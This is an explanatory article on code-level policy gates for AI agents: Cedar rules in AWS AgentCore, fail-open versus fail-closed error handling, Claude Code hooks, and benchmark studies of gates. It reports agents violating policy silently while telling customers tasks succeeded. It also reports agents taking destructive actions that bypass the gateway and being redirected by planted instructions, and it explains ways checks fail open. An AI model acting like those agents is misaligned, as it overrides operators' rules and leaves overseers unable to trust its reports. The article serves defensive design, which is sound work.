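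Policy uses default deny, but developers can still end up with negative control, depending on how they write the rules.

### From a tool call to a decision

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a sample refund through the gate. The gateway receives the agent's tool call together with a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the user. The token belongs to user-123, whose username is "refund-agent", and the call asks a tool named RefundTool__process_refund to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway turns these into a request with four parts:

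- the *principal*, or who is asking: user-123, with the username and other details from the token
- the *action*, or what they want to do: run RefundTool__process_refund
- the *resource*, or what they want to use: the gateway that offers the tool
- the *context*, or the details of the call: order 12345 and an amount of 450

In AgentCore, the resource is always a gateway, even when the call refunds an order. The order number is one of the call's arguments.

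Cedar has two kinds of rules, permits and forbids. The sample rule permits this action on this gateway if the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is less than 500. A rule matches a request if it covers the principal, action and resource and its conditions hold. Cedar then decides as follows:

allow if and only if (at least one permit matches) ∧ (no forbid matches)

The $450 refund matches the permit, and there are no forbids, so the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If the agent asked for $600 instead, the username would still be right but the amount would be too high, so the permit wouldn't match. The gateway would deny the call even though no rule forbids it. An engine with no rules denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

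A single matching forbid overrides any number of permits. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $450 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both the permit and the forbid, so the gateway denies it. The shop could also forbid refunds to accounts with a fraud flag. Under XACML's deny-unless-permit method, a permit would override that rule.

Permits, however, are alternatives, as in XACML. A call needs to match only one of them, so the sample rule has to contain both of its conditions.

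AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports a proof that the software follows this decision rule and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't change any data. A decision typically takes less than a millisecond, even with hundreds of rules. However, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so an error can disable a rule that forbids an action.

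In log-only mode, the gate records each decision but lets every call through. Before enforcing its rules, a shop can use this mode to count the legitimate refunds they would block.

### What the token proves and what the model supplies

In the sample refund, the username comes from the token and the amount comes from the model. They deserve different amounts of trust.

A login service issues and signs the token, so nobody can change the username without invalidating the signature. AgentCore's hosting service verifies that signature, as AWS explains on its security blog. Nothing the model reads or writes can alter the token.

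But a token only proves who logged in. If instructions planted in an email cause the agent to try to refund a stranger's order, the call still carries a valid token and meets the username condition, so only the gate's other conditions can block it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates the difference with a bulk-discount rule. The customer must have Platinum status and order at least 50 items, none of them limited editions or seasonal specials. The status comes from the token, so the model can't supply a false one. The quantity and product types come from the model's call, and the rule can only restrict them to permitted values.

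How much protection that gives depends on what the tool does with the argument. The refund tool presumably pays out the amount in the call, so limiting that amount limits the payment, even if the model's reasons for the refund are wrong.

Arguments that describe the order are less useful. If the model leaves "limited_edition" out of the product types, the gate allows the discount, and only a check inside the discount tool could stop it. In the same AWS post, one version of the 90-day refund rule takes the order date from the call. If the model misread the date or an attacker misled it, this rule could allow a refund on a two-year-old order.

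The rule can't look up the real date. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use details from the token and the call's arguments, but it can't access the order record. Of the shop's four refund conditions, only the customer's identity can come from the token. Ownership, the amount paid and the order's age depend on the record.

AgentCore uses an interceptor, which is code that the company writes and the gateway runs before it checks the rules. The interceptor can query a database and add the results to the call. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which reproduces an AWS tutorial from June 2026, uses one to add the user's location. The code overwrites any location that the model put in the same field.

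An interceptor for refunds could supply the purchase date and the amount already refunded in the same way. If the interceptor is correct, the rules would then have reliable values to check. But Cedar receives these values among the call's ordinary arguments, so a rule doesn't show whether a date came from the database or the model, and developers have to keep track of that themselves.

Plain Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so an agent could issue ten refunds of $450 because each is under the $500 limit. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how a company can use it to require an earlier approval or cap a running total.

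Even these totals depend on an input from outside the gate. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that they cover a single session and that the caller supplies the session's ID. The totals restart from zero in each new session, so the shop would have to prevent the agent from choosing its own session ID. It would still need another control to limit a customer's refunds across several chats.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, rules can also use a guardrail's output, such as a score for how likely a text is to contain an attack. The code that compares the score with a threshold is deterministic, but the score is an estimate.

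### Outside the agent and its tools

AWS argues that a company should treat the model as untrusted and therefore needs a separate gate. Attackers can plant instructions in what the model reads, and nobody can predict all its mistakes. A limit in the system prompt is weak because the model that might break it also has to enforce it.

Checks written into the agent's or the tools' code are more robust, but AWS objects that they become hard to audit when a company has many tools, each with its own security logic. With a gateway, an auditor can read one set of rules, and the security team can change a limit without editing every tool that uses it.

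AWS also considers fixed workflows and human approval as ways to keep agents safe. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty, but it also removes most of the reason for using an agent. Human approval remains useful for critical operations, but an agent loses much of its autonomy if it has to wait for approval.

The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so its rules don't apply when an agent connects to a tool directly. Companies don't always remove these direct connections. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, another AWS repost, lists two options for each team to choose between: requiring the gateway or keeping older, direct connections alongside it.

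The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so even a gateway with perfect rules wouldn't have received it. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the function that causes the side effect. A check there covers every caller, including those that bypass the gateway. The deletion function ran on Railway's servers, so Railway would have had to add the check for it to help PocketOS.

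To make the gateway the only route to the tools, a company has to keep the tools' passwords and access tokens where the agent can't read them. It can also restrict the network connections of the computer the agent runs on. Nvidia's OpenShell, a sandbox that isolates agents from other systems, can enforce such rules and is adopting Cedar as the language for them (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). A company could use a sandbox to block every connection except the one to the gateway, and let the gateway's rules decide on individual tool calls.

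The gateway also limits which tools are shown to the model. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway evaluates its rules using the values it already has, such as the user, and leaves the arguments open. If this is enough to show that the rules would deny a tool whatever its arguments, the gateway omits that tool from the list. The refund tool stays on the list because some refunds are below $500. A new store-credit tool is omitted because no rule permits it.

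Hiding a denied tool from the model adds little protection, because the gateway would deny the call anyway. AWS writes that hiding it eliminates a class of risk, since a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. This is slightly overstated, because a model could guess the tool's name or read it in an old document. Hiding the tool mainly helps the agent avoid wasting steps on calls that can't succeed, and the shorter list makes it less likely to pick the wrong tool.

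Hiding tools also has a small drawback. An agent that can't see the store-credit tool may tell customers that the shop doesn't offer store credit. Because the agent never tries the call, the log contains no refusal to alert anyone to the missing permit.

### One broad permit

The AWS tutorial that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted describes an insurance company whose agent has five tools for looking up claims data. Policyholders may see their own claims but not the summary of everyone's. Since the engine denies everything by default, the tutorial starts with a permit that lets every authenticated user call every tool on the gateway. It then adds a forbid that stops policyholders from calling the summary tool.

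This is negative control. The engine still denies by default, but every call matches the broad permit, so the default never applies. If the company adds a sixth tool, all of its users can call it immediately.

One of the original five tools, the audit tool, already has this problem. The tutorial reserves the login audit logs for administrators, but the forbid rule covers only the summary tool, so these rules also let policyholders call the audit tool. The tutorial's database has its own access limits, which may still protect the logs.

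A later version of the example adds two forbid rules based on location. One stops European users from looking up individual claims, and the other stops users whose location is "RESTRICTED" from using any of the five tools. An interceptor supplies the location and writes "UNKNOWN" for a user it can't find. Neither rule covers "UNKNOWN". For a user who wants to look up individual claims, the table compares these rules with a single permit rule that names the acceptable location.

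| Location | Broad permit with forbids | Permit only if the location is "US" |
|---|---|---|
| US | allows | allows |
| EU | blocks | blocks |
| RESTRICTED | blocks | blocks |
| UNKNOWN | allows | blocks |

The interceptor correctly recorded the location as unknown, but the rules then treated an unknown location as acceptable. The forbid rule for restricted users also lists the five tools by name, so those users could call a sixth tool as well.

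Developers can easily write either version without noticing the difference. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* includes both among its example rules for viewing a model's results. The first has a permit for all results and a forbid for those with "high" sensitivity, while the second has only a permit for results with "low" or "medium" sensitivity. The two versions treat these three labels the same way, but if someone adds a "critical" label, the first version lets users view those results because its forbid doesn't match the new label.

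The word "permit" doesn't show that a policy uses positive control. An example in AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* allows all actions unless the user is suspended, and Cedar expresses this as a single permit with an exception. A better test is whether the call would run if the tool were new or the user's record were blank.

A company with thousands of tools can save work by writing permits that let groups of users call groups of tools. Broad permits also save work, but group permits leave everything else blocked.

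Forbids are still useful when the permits are narrow. AWS recommends them for restrictions that must hold even if someone later writes a permit that is too broad by mistake. A forbid can also serve as an emergency stop. In AWS's *Common policy patterns*, one forbid without any conditions disables every tool on the gateway.

### What automated analysis can detect

Cedar is such a limited language that software can analyse its rules before they take effect. AWS's Cedar Analysis translates the rules into logical formulas, which lets it check every possible request rather than the selection that testing would try. For example, it can check whether a new set of rules allows any request that the old set denies.

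AWS gives examples of four problems that the analysis detects:

- **A rule that never allows anything.** A refund permit requires the customer's status to be both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or".
- **A rule that always allows an action.** A discount permit applies if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100.
- **A conflict.** A permit lets Gold customers have refunds below $100, but a forbid blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the permit has no effect.
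- **A change that widens access.** A rule used to exclude limited editions from a discount. The new version excludes them only in orders of more than 200 items.

The last is the easiest to miss. The new version's extra condition narrows an exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, even though the rule looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new rules are "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds. Raman gives this kind of policy comparison as one reason for choosing Cedar for OpenShell.

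When a developer adds a rule, AgentCore analyses it together with the existing ones. By default, it rejects the rule if it finds a problem, although AWS's *CreatePolicy* documents a setting that ignores the findings. It also rejects a rule that names a nonexistent tool, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. AWS runs similar checks on rules that a language model drafts from plain English.

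This check catches some of the typing errors that Saltzer and Schroeder worried would go unnoticed. If the shop misspells the refund tool's name in a forbid rule, AgentCore rejects the rule instead of storing one that never applies. It would presumably miss a misspelled fraud flag if the flag came from the token, because AgentCore generates its list of valid names from the tools and their arguments.

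The analysis itself can contain mistakes. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that subtle errors in translating rules into formulas can silently make the results wrong, and that testing alone is unlikely to find them. Cedar's developers therefore write formal proofs that each new analysis is correct.

Even a correct analysis can't show whether a rule is the one the company needs. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example, apparently by accident. It gives the requirement as refunds "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The analysis wouldn't flag this rule, because the rule allows some requests, denies others, and doesn't conflict with anything.

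If a developer corrected the rule, the comparison would show that the new version is more permissive. It would show the same thing if the developer typed 5,000 instead of 500, so someone who knows the refund policy has to decide whether the change is right.

Analyzing a rule alone also can't reveal that a condition is missing. For example, the sample refund rule doesn't check who owns the order, and nothing in the rule shows that it should. The same limit applies to Greenlight, a newer AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

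The always-allows check flags permits that have no conditions, like the broad permit in the insurance example. "Allow all actions unless the user is suspended" would probably pass, because it denies suspended users. The check tests only whether a permit has any exceptions, not whether it has enough.

Dogwood's rules about earlier calls are even harder to verify, because Cedar's analysis tools don't support them. AWS gives the example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, a rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero and allows all three. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The two rules differ by one word, and both would work if a developer tested them with one transfer after another.

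## What should happen when the check itself fails?

A gate with the right rules can still fail to apply them because a value is missing, a script has crashed or a database isn't responding. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error and decides from the rest.

### A skipped permit and a skipped forbid

Because Cedar skips a rule that produces an error, an error in a permit fails closed, but an error in a forbid can fail open. Suppose the shop permits refunds below $500, and a call arrives without an amount. The permit produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the gateway denies the refund because nothing else permits it. Now suppose the call includes the amount, but the shop also forbids refunds to accounts with a fraud flag, and this customer's record has no fraud flag field. Cedar skips the forbid, the permit still matches, and the refund goes through.

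One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in Cedar policies, gives an example where skipping makes a rule useless. A company lets users connect to all of its endpoints, the addresses where its systems accept connections. A forbid rule blocks the admin endpoint unless viaAdminNetwork is true. The software that builds the requests sets this value to true for calls from the admin network and omits it for all other calls.

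| Where the call comes from | viaAdminNetwork | What Cedar does with the forbid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The admin network | true | finds that the exception applies | allows |
| Elsewhere, if the software recorded "false" | false | applies it | denies |
| Elsewhere, as the software actually works | missing | skips it because of the error | allows |

The forbid never blocks anything, because the calls the company wanted to stop are exactly the ones that lack the value.

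According to Cedar's documentation, each response contains the decision and diagnostics that identify any rules that failed with an error. An application that reads only "Allow" will miss these errors.

### Repairing the rule

The author of the rule can test whether the value exists before using it. The exception in the forbid then becomes:

unless { context has "viaAdminNetwork" && context.viaAdminNetwork == true }

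If the value is missing, the first half is false, so Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half. The exception doesn't apply, and the forbid blocks the connection.

It matters where the test goes. The shop could repair its fraud rule in either of these ways:

- forbid the refund *when* the account has a fraud-flag field and its value is true
- forbid the refund *unless* the account has a fraud-flag field and its value is false

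If the account has no such field, the first version does nothing. A Cedar design proposal describes a similar rule about private files as a "no-op" when the fields are missing. The refund goes through as it did before the repair, but the diagnostics no longer contain an error, so the shop has lost its only sign of the problem. The second version blocks the refund. Although written as a forbid, it works as an enabling condition because it requires evidence that the account is clear.

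Cedar also has a validator, which compares the rules with a schema. The schema describes the fields that each record must or may have. According to Cedar's security guide, the validator detects rules that use an optional field without testing whether it is present, and rules that pass don't produce errors on data that fits the schema. But it would presumably accept both versions of the fraud rule, since both include that test.

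The application can also deny any request whose diagnostics contain an error. This covers mistakes that nobody found when writing the rules. Cedar's designers considered making this the default but decided against it.

### Why Cedar skips errors

One reason to skip a faulty policy is that an application might otherwise work well with 100 policies and then suddenly deny every request because the 101st has an error. Developers who want stricter behavior can still have the application read the diagnostics. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open for a similar reason.

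Software that stops on an error can do a lot of damage. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. *What Now?* (Brooker, 2025) describes the online argument about error handling that followed, which started with a single line, ".unwrap()", in Cloudflare's account of the failure. In the programming language Rust, this makes a program stop if the preceding step returned an error.

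Still, denying on error would usually do less harm than the example of the 101st policy suggests. Cedar first checks whether a policy's scope covers the request's principal, action and resource, and that step can't produce an error. It evaluates the policy's conditions only if all three match. A faulty forbid policy that covers only issue_refund can therefore produce errors only on refund requests. If the application denied those requests, the agent could still look up orders. Only a faulty policy with a very broad scope could stop everything.

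An application could also deny only when the failed policy is a forbid. A failed permit can't have caused a wrong approval, because Cedar allows a request only if another permit matches it. The diagnostics identify the failed policies, so this should take little code.

Cerbos, another engine for access rules, added a strict mode in its August 2026 release. The July release still treated a condition with an error as false, even in rules that deny access, so a faulty denial had no effect. In strict mode, an error denies only the affected action, and an error in a shared variable denies only the actions whose conditions use it (Cerbos, 2026). This avoids most of the damage that worried Cedar's designers.

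The July release also added an optional flag that lets Cerbos automatically disable a whole policy if it is invalid, so that one broken policy doesn't block the others. A company that uses the flag should check whether any of the disabled policies contained denials.

A product's label may not tell you how it handles errors. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes its Cedar-based gate as fail-closed, but a forbid policy that produces an error could still let a call through unless the gate also reads Cedar's diagnostics.

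### A broken script in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code can add their own gates, called *hooks*, which are checks that run at set points in a session. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and is often a script. Claude Code gives the script the details of the call, then reads its *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it finishes.

When a hook script exits with code 0 and doesn't print a decision to deny the call, the call goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may still block it or require the user's approval. Exit code 2 blocks the call.

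Claude Code's *Hooks reference* says that, by default, nearly every other outcome lets the call continue to those rules. This includes exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, so a programmer who follows the convention may write a check that never blocks anything. The call also continues if the script crashes, reaches its time limit (ten minutes by default), or never runs because someone mistyped its path.

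The user sees an error notice, and the reference advises watching for it the first time a hook runs. When an agent works unattended, there may be nobody to see the notice.

Version 2.1.295 introduced a setting that makes a hook fail closed. If the user adds "onFailure": "block", a failed hook blocks the call.

| What the script does | Default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 and prints nothing | continues | continues |
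| Exits with code 2 | blocks | blocks |
| Exits with code 1 and prints nothing | continues | blocks |
| Doesn't exist | continues | blocks |
| Reaches its time limit | continues | blocks |
| Exits with code 0 but prints a malformed decision | continues | blocks |
| Exits with code 1 but prints a valid decision to allow the call | continues | blocks |

If a hook is a web service, a broken connection or an error status also counts as a failure. Hooks that call a tool on a connected server don't have the setting, so they let the call being checked continue if that server is unreachable. The reference suggests testing the setting by leaving out the script and asking Claude to run a harmless command such as "ls", which lists files.

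The onFailure setting can't detect an error that the script hides. One of the reference's sample scripts blocks commands that contain "rm -rf", which deletes files and folders. The script extracts the command from the call with a small program named jq, which the reference tells readers to install first. Without jq, the script would get an empty command, find no "rm -rf" in it and exit with code 0. Claude Code would count this as a success, so the hook wouldn't stop the deletion even with onFailure set to "block".

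The sample script uses negative control. Under positive control, a script would exit with code 0 only after finding the command on a list of permitted commands, and with code 2 otherwise. Without jq, this second script would block every command, and the user would soon find out why.

### Where Claude Code blocks by default

Some of Claude Code's checks fail closed without the setting. Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can use a *callback*, a function in their own program, instead of a script. According to Claude Code's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, if a callback reaches its time limit while checking a tool call or a user's prompt, Claude Code blocks that call or prompt. It also blocks a requested change of model, because "a hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch".

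That follows the logic of positive control, but only for callbacks that timed out. A callback that failed in another way could let the action run. Anthropic added the onFailure setting for callbacks on 3 November 2026 so that developers could block the action in those cases too (Claude Code, 2026).

The default response to a failed check can depend on what other software is installed. On Windows, Claude Code normally runs hook scripts in Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows. If it can't find Git Bash, it uses PowerShell, and a failed PreToolUse script can then block the call by default. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same unedited hook stops blocking on failure. Setting onFailure explicitly prevents this.

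### What failing closed costs

An action that has to pass several checks can run only while all of them are working. With n independent checks, each available a fraction a of the time, a gate that fails closed refuses this share of legitimate actions:

1 − aⁿ

If ten checks are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A gate that needs all ten would refuse almost one in ten legitimate refunds even if every rule were correct. If a task needed five such actions and failures were independent across actions, about 40% of tasks would be refused at least once. To keep refusals below 1% for a single action, each check would have to be available about 99.9% of the time.

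Real checks are often not independent. If all ten depend on one database and nothing else fails, they all fail together and the gate refuses only 1% of actions, compared with 10% if no two checks ever failed at the same time. The shop can therefore refuse fewer actions, without dropping any conditions, by making the checks depend on fewer services. For example, it could read the order record once and use it to check the ownership, amount and age.

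### When blocking is worth the cost

When a check can't reach a decision, the shop can compare costs as it would for an unanticipated request. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and D the cost of blocking a legitimate action, blocking is cheaper when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

p × (H + D) > D

p > D / (H + D)

If a false block costs $5 and the harm would cost $5,000, the break-even probability of harm is 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%. The gate should therefore block the action if more than about one in a thousand such actions would be harmful. The figures in the table are illustrative.

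| Action | Cost of a false block (D) | Cost of the harm (H) | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | $0.50 | $1 | 33% |
| Refund $60 | $5 | $60 | 7.7% |
| Refund $5,000 | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Delete a customer database | $50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |
| Close a leaking valve | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 99% |

The shop can't use its normal rate of bad refunds as p, because checks don't fail at random. In the admin example, the value was missing from every call from outside the admin network, so a missing value was strong evidence that the rule should apply. An attacker who knows that the gate fails open could also cause a failure by overloading the fraud service, then ask for a refund.

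For expensive actions, a rough estimate of how many would be harmful is often enough to decide whether to block them. When the fraud check is down, few shops could be confident that fewer than one in a thousand $5,000 refunds would be harmful, so most should block those refunds until the check works again.

The harm from false blocks can also grow as an outage continues. Delaying one refund by ten minutes does little harm, but refusing all refunds for two days could lose customers. A shop might therefore block all refunds at first, then have staff review them if the outage continues.

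### Retries and people

Many failures are brief, so the gate can run the check again. If each of the ten checks fails at random on 1% of requests, a single retry reduces its failure rate to 0.01%, and the gate then refuses only about 0.1% of legitimate actions. But a service with 99% availability could instead be down for three and a half days straight once a year, and retrying for a few seconds wouldn't help.

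A check that only reads data is safe to repeat, but the action it guards may not be. If the payment provider sends a refund but its reply gets lost, a second attempt could refund the customer twice. Having the gate retry the check before the refund function runs is therefore safer than having the agent repeat the whole call after an unclear error.

The message returned to the agent also needs to distinguish an action the gate refused from one it couldn't check. Before version 2.1.210, Claude Code reported a timed-out hook callback to the model as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for input. It now reports that the hook didn't respond in time, so the model can continue with other work.

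If retries fail, the gate can send the action to a person. Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right. For the $5,000 refund, a review is then the cheapest choice when p is between 0.04% and 60%. Below that range, the expected cost of letting the action run, p × $5,000, is less than $2. Above it, the expected cost of blocking, (1 − p) × $5, is less than $2.

Reviewers can't always handle the volume, though. If a shop processes 10,000 legitimate refunds a day and its gate can't check 9.6% of them, staff have about 960 to review, which takes 32 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers may also lack the information that the gate was missing. If the order database is down, a reviewer can't look up the purchase date and needs another source, such as the customer's emailed receipt.

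In Claude Code, a hook can let a person decide on a call by returning "ask", which shows the user a permission prompt. When another program is running Claude Code, the hook can also return "defer". The session then pauses while that program collects an answer. The hook runs again when the session resumes, so it can check the latest data.

A script that has crashed can't return either decision, and onFailure offers only "continue" and "block". If developers want a person to review calls when a database is down, for example, they have to catch that error inside the script. Deferring also works only when the model's turn contains a single tool call. If there are several, Claude Code ignores the deferral with a warning and applies the ordinary permission rules to the call.

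### When refusing is the danger

Blocking isn't always safe. Claude Code's Stop hooks run when the agent is about to finish, and a Stop hook that blocks sends the agent back to work. If a broken Stop hook failed closed, the agent would have to keep working because of a fault it can't repair. The onFailure setting therefore has no effect on Stop hooks, and a Stop callback that times out lets the agent stop.

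One Cloud Please gives the example of a "break-glass" account, which a company keeps for emergencies. A permit allows a login if it comes through the primary site or the user has a break-glass account, but the permit has a typo in the name of the field that identifies these accounts. While the primary site is up, the first condition is true and Cedar never evaluates the second, so logins work. When the site goes down, Cedar reaches the misspelled field, gets an error and skips the permit, so the emergency account can't log in when the company needs it.

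This misspelling would stay hidden until the emergency, although Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes in granting permission tend to show up quickly as refusals. Cedar's validator would catch it if the company had a schema. A test login with the break-glass account while the primary site was switched off would also catch it.

Under the break-even rule, the command in the valve example should run unless harm is almost certain. The same reasoning can apply to cancelling a stolen access token or suspending a payment card. A mistaken cancellation or suspension can cause trouble, but the company can usually reverse it, while a delay could give a thief more time.

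An exception of this kind should be as narrow as possible. A plant could let its agent close the valve when the check is down but still require a working check to open it. A shop could let its agent suspend cards during an outage but not issue refunds. An attacker who broke the check might then get customers' cards suspended, but couldn't take money through refunds.

A refusal can also leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent exchanges a jacket by cancelling the old order and then creating a new one. If the gate loses its connection after the cancellation and blocks the new order, the customer has neither. The shop could avoid most such cases by combining the two steps into one tool that checks every condition before it changes anything and restores the old order if the new one fails.

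## Do gates in code stop violations that instructions do not?

In tests on simulated customer service, agents with a company's policy in their prompts still made tool calls that the policy forbids, and gates in code blocked those calls. The agents didn't always complete more tasks as a result. Some models rarely broke the rules even without gates, and some gates blocked legitimate work.

### Violations that raise no error

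Most of the evidence comes from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight, and the agent has tools that read and change the airline's database. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, and in some tasks the right response is to refuse. At the end, the benchmark checks whether the database matches the state that correct handling would have produced.

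The tools don't enforce the policy. A cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. The call then succeeds without an error even if the fare rules forbid the cancellation. The agent tells the customer that the reservation is cancelled, and the transcript looks fine.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu found that 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, were silent in this way: the database ended up wrong, but no tool reported an error. Some of these may not have been policy violations, since an agent that books the wrong flight also fails silently. But any silent failure is harder to fix, because the operator doesn't know which conversations to run again.

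### Four gates and fifty tasks

They then wrote four gates, which read the database but can't change it and don't call a model:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the reservation qualifies under the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already flown.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags.
- The passenger gate blocks changes to the number of passengers.
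- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times without the gates and five times with them. Its successes rose from 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without the gates to 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 21 percentage points. In a second run with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

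The second run makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same tasks as the first. There was no separate set of tasks to test the gates on, so the results don't show how well the gates would handle new requests.

The gates also made the agent more consistent. It succeeded in all five attempts on 13 of the 50 tasks (26%) with the gates and on 4 (8%) without them.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rate on the other 24 tasks rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

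The agent still failed 145 times with the gates, down from 176 without them. If 78% of the original failures in this run were silent, the gates eliminated fewer than a quarter of the silent ones.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This test had five attempts per task and no second run. The confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. On three tasks, the gates fired and the agent did worse than without them.

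### How accurate was each gate?

The study also audited each gate by comparing the calls it blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counted as correct if the reference solution didn't make that call, and as false if it did. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that wasn't part of the main test.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
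| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would have seen a large improvement and might not have noticed that the gate was blocking ordinary baggage requests.

*Reason Less, Verify More* attributes almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate. The gate's record supports this, but the results of removing one gate at a time from the set of five are less clear. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, far less than expected if it were responsible for most of the gain. Removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes. Differences this small may be mostly noise.

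The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate checks the database, so the customer's lies don't affect its decision.

The study argues that better instructions couldn't have helped here, because the model had the rule but was misled about the facts. That goes a little too far, since an instruction to check the customer's claims against the record might have helped, though the study didn't test one.

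### Tools that already enforce the rules

There were fewer violations for the gates to stop in two comparison domains. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already check many of the rules, so a gate that makes the same checks is redundant. For example, if an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing.

On eight retail tasks, success fell from 40 of 64 attempts without gates to 37 with them. The drop could be chance, but much of it came from a buggy gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. In the other comparison domain, BFCL, a general test of function calling, a simple gate never fired in 200 test cases, and success barely changed.

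A shop that controls its own tools could therefore put its refund conditions inside issue_refund instead of adding a separate gate.

Retail tools don't catch every violation, however. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested FORGE, a gate whose rules can refer to earlier messages and tool calls. They also searched 1,368 retail conversations, run without the gate, for two kinds of violation that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 conversations, agents looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these received full marks. Agents also changed the address on orders that the policy no longer allowed them to change, and most of those conversations received full marks too.

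A gate that stopped these calls would hardly have changed the score. Success rates can therefore understate what a gate prevents, especially when a rule concerns the order of steps and the database ends up the same whether or not the agent follows it.

### Positive or negative control?

The four gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* combine positive and negative control. The cancellation gate is positive control for one tool, because it requires the reservation to be eligible. The passenger gate is a prohibition. Together, the four gates are negative control, because any call that no gate rejects goes through, including calls to tools without a gate and calls whose gate crashed during the check.

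The experiment compared these gates with no gates, so it supports putting checks in code. It can't show whether positive control works better than negative control, because no version of the agent ran under a rule that blocked every action that wasn't explicitly allowed.

The airline tasks wouldn't suit that comparison anyway. The two designs behave differently when a tool has no rule or a fact is missing, and the benchmark has a fixed set of tools and a mostly complete database. Someone would have to add new tools or delete records to see a difference.

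FORGE supports both designs. A matching denial blocks the call, and otherwise a matching permission allows it. If neither matches, the company's chosen default applies. The published airline and retail rules are denials, but a different test used permissions. In that test, a group of agents answered medical questions using drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. A request for a label could run only if a supervisor had approved it in the same session and the user had the right role.

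With only instructions, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. FORGE blocked every such request, and the agents then obtained approval and continued. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with and without the gate, but the gate increased the average time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds. The test is small and uses one older model, GPT-4.1, but it compares positive control with instructions.

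FORGE's airline cancellation rule also works like positive control, although it is written as a denial. It blocks the call unless the recorded facts show that the policy allows the cancellation. If FORGE can't establish a fact, it treats that fact as false, so missing evidence of eligibility counts against the cancellation.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a gate with negative control. A model extracts facts from the conversation, and a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true) compares them with the rules. The solver allows a tool call if at least one way of filling in the missing facts breaks no rule. Under positive control, the call would have to satisfy the rules however the missing facts turned out.

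An early version of their cancellation rule shows the risk. It permitted customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid them to cancel later. The solver found no contradiction in a later cancellation, so the gate allowed it. The rule needed "only if" instead of "if", which changes it from a permission to an enabling condition.

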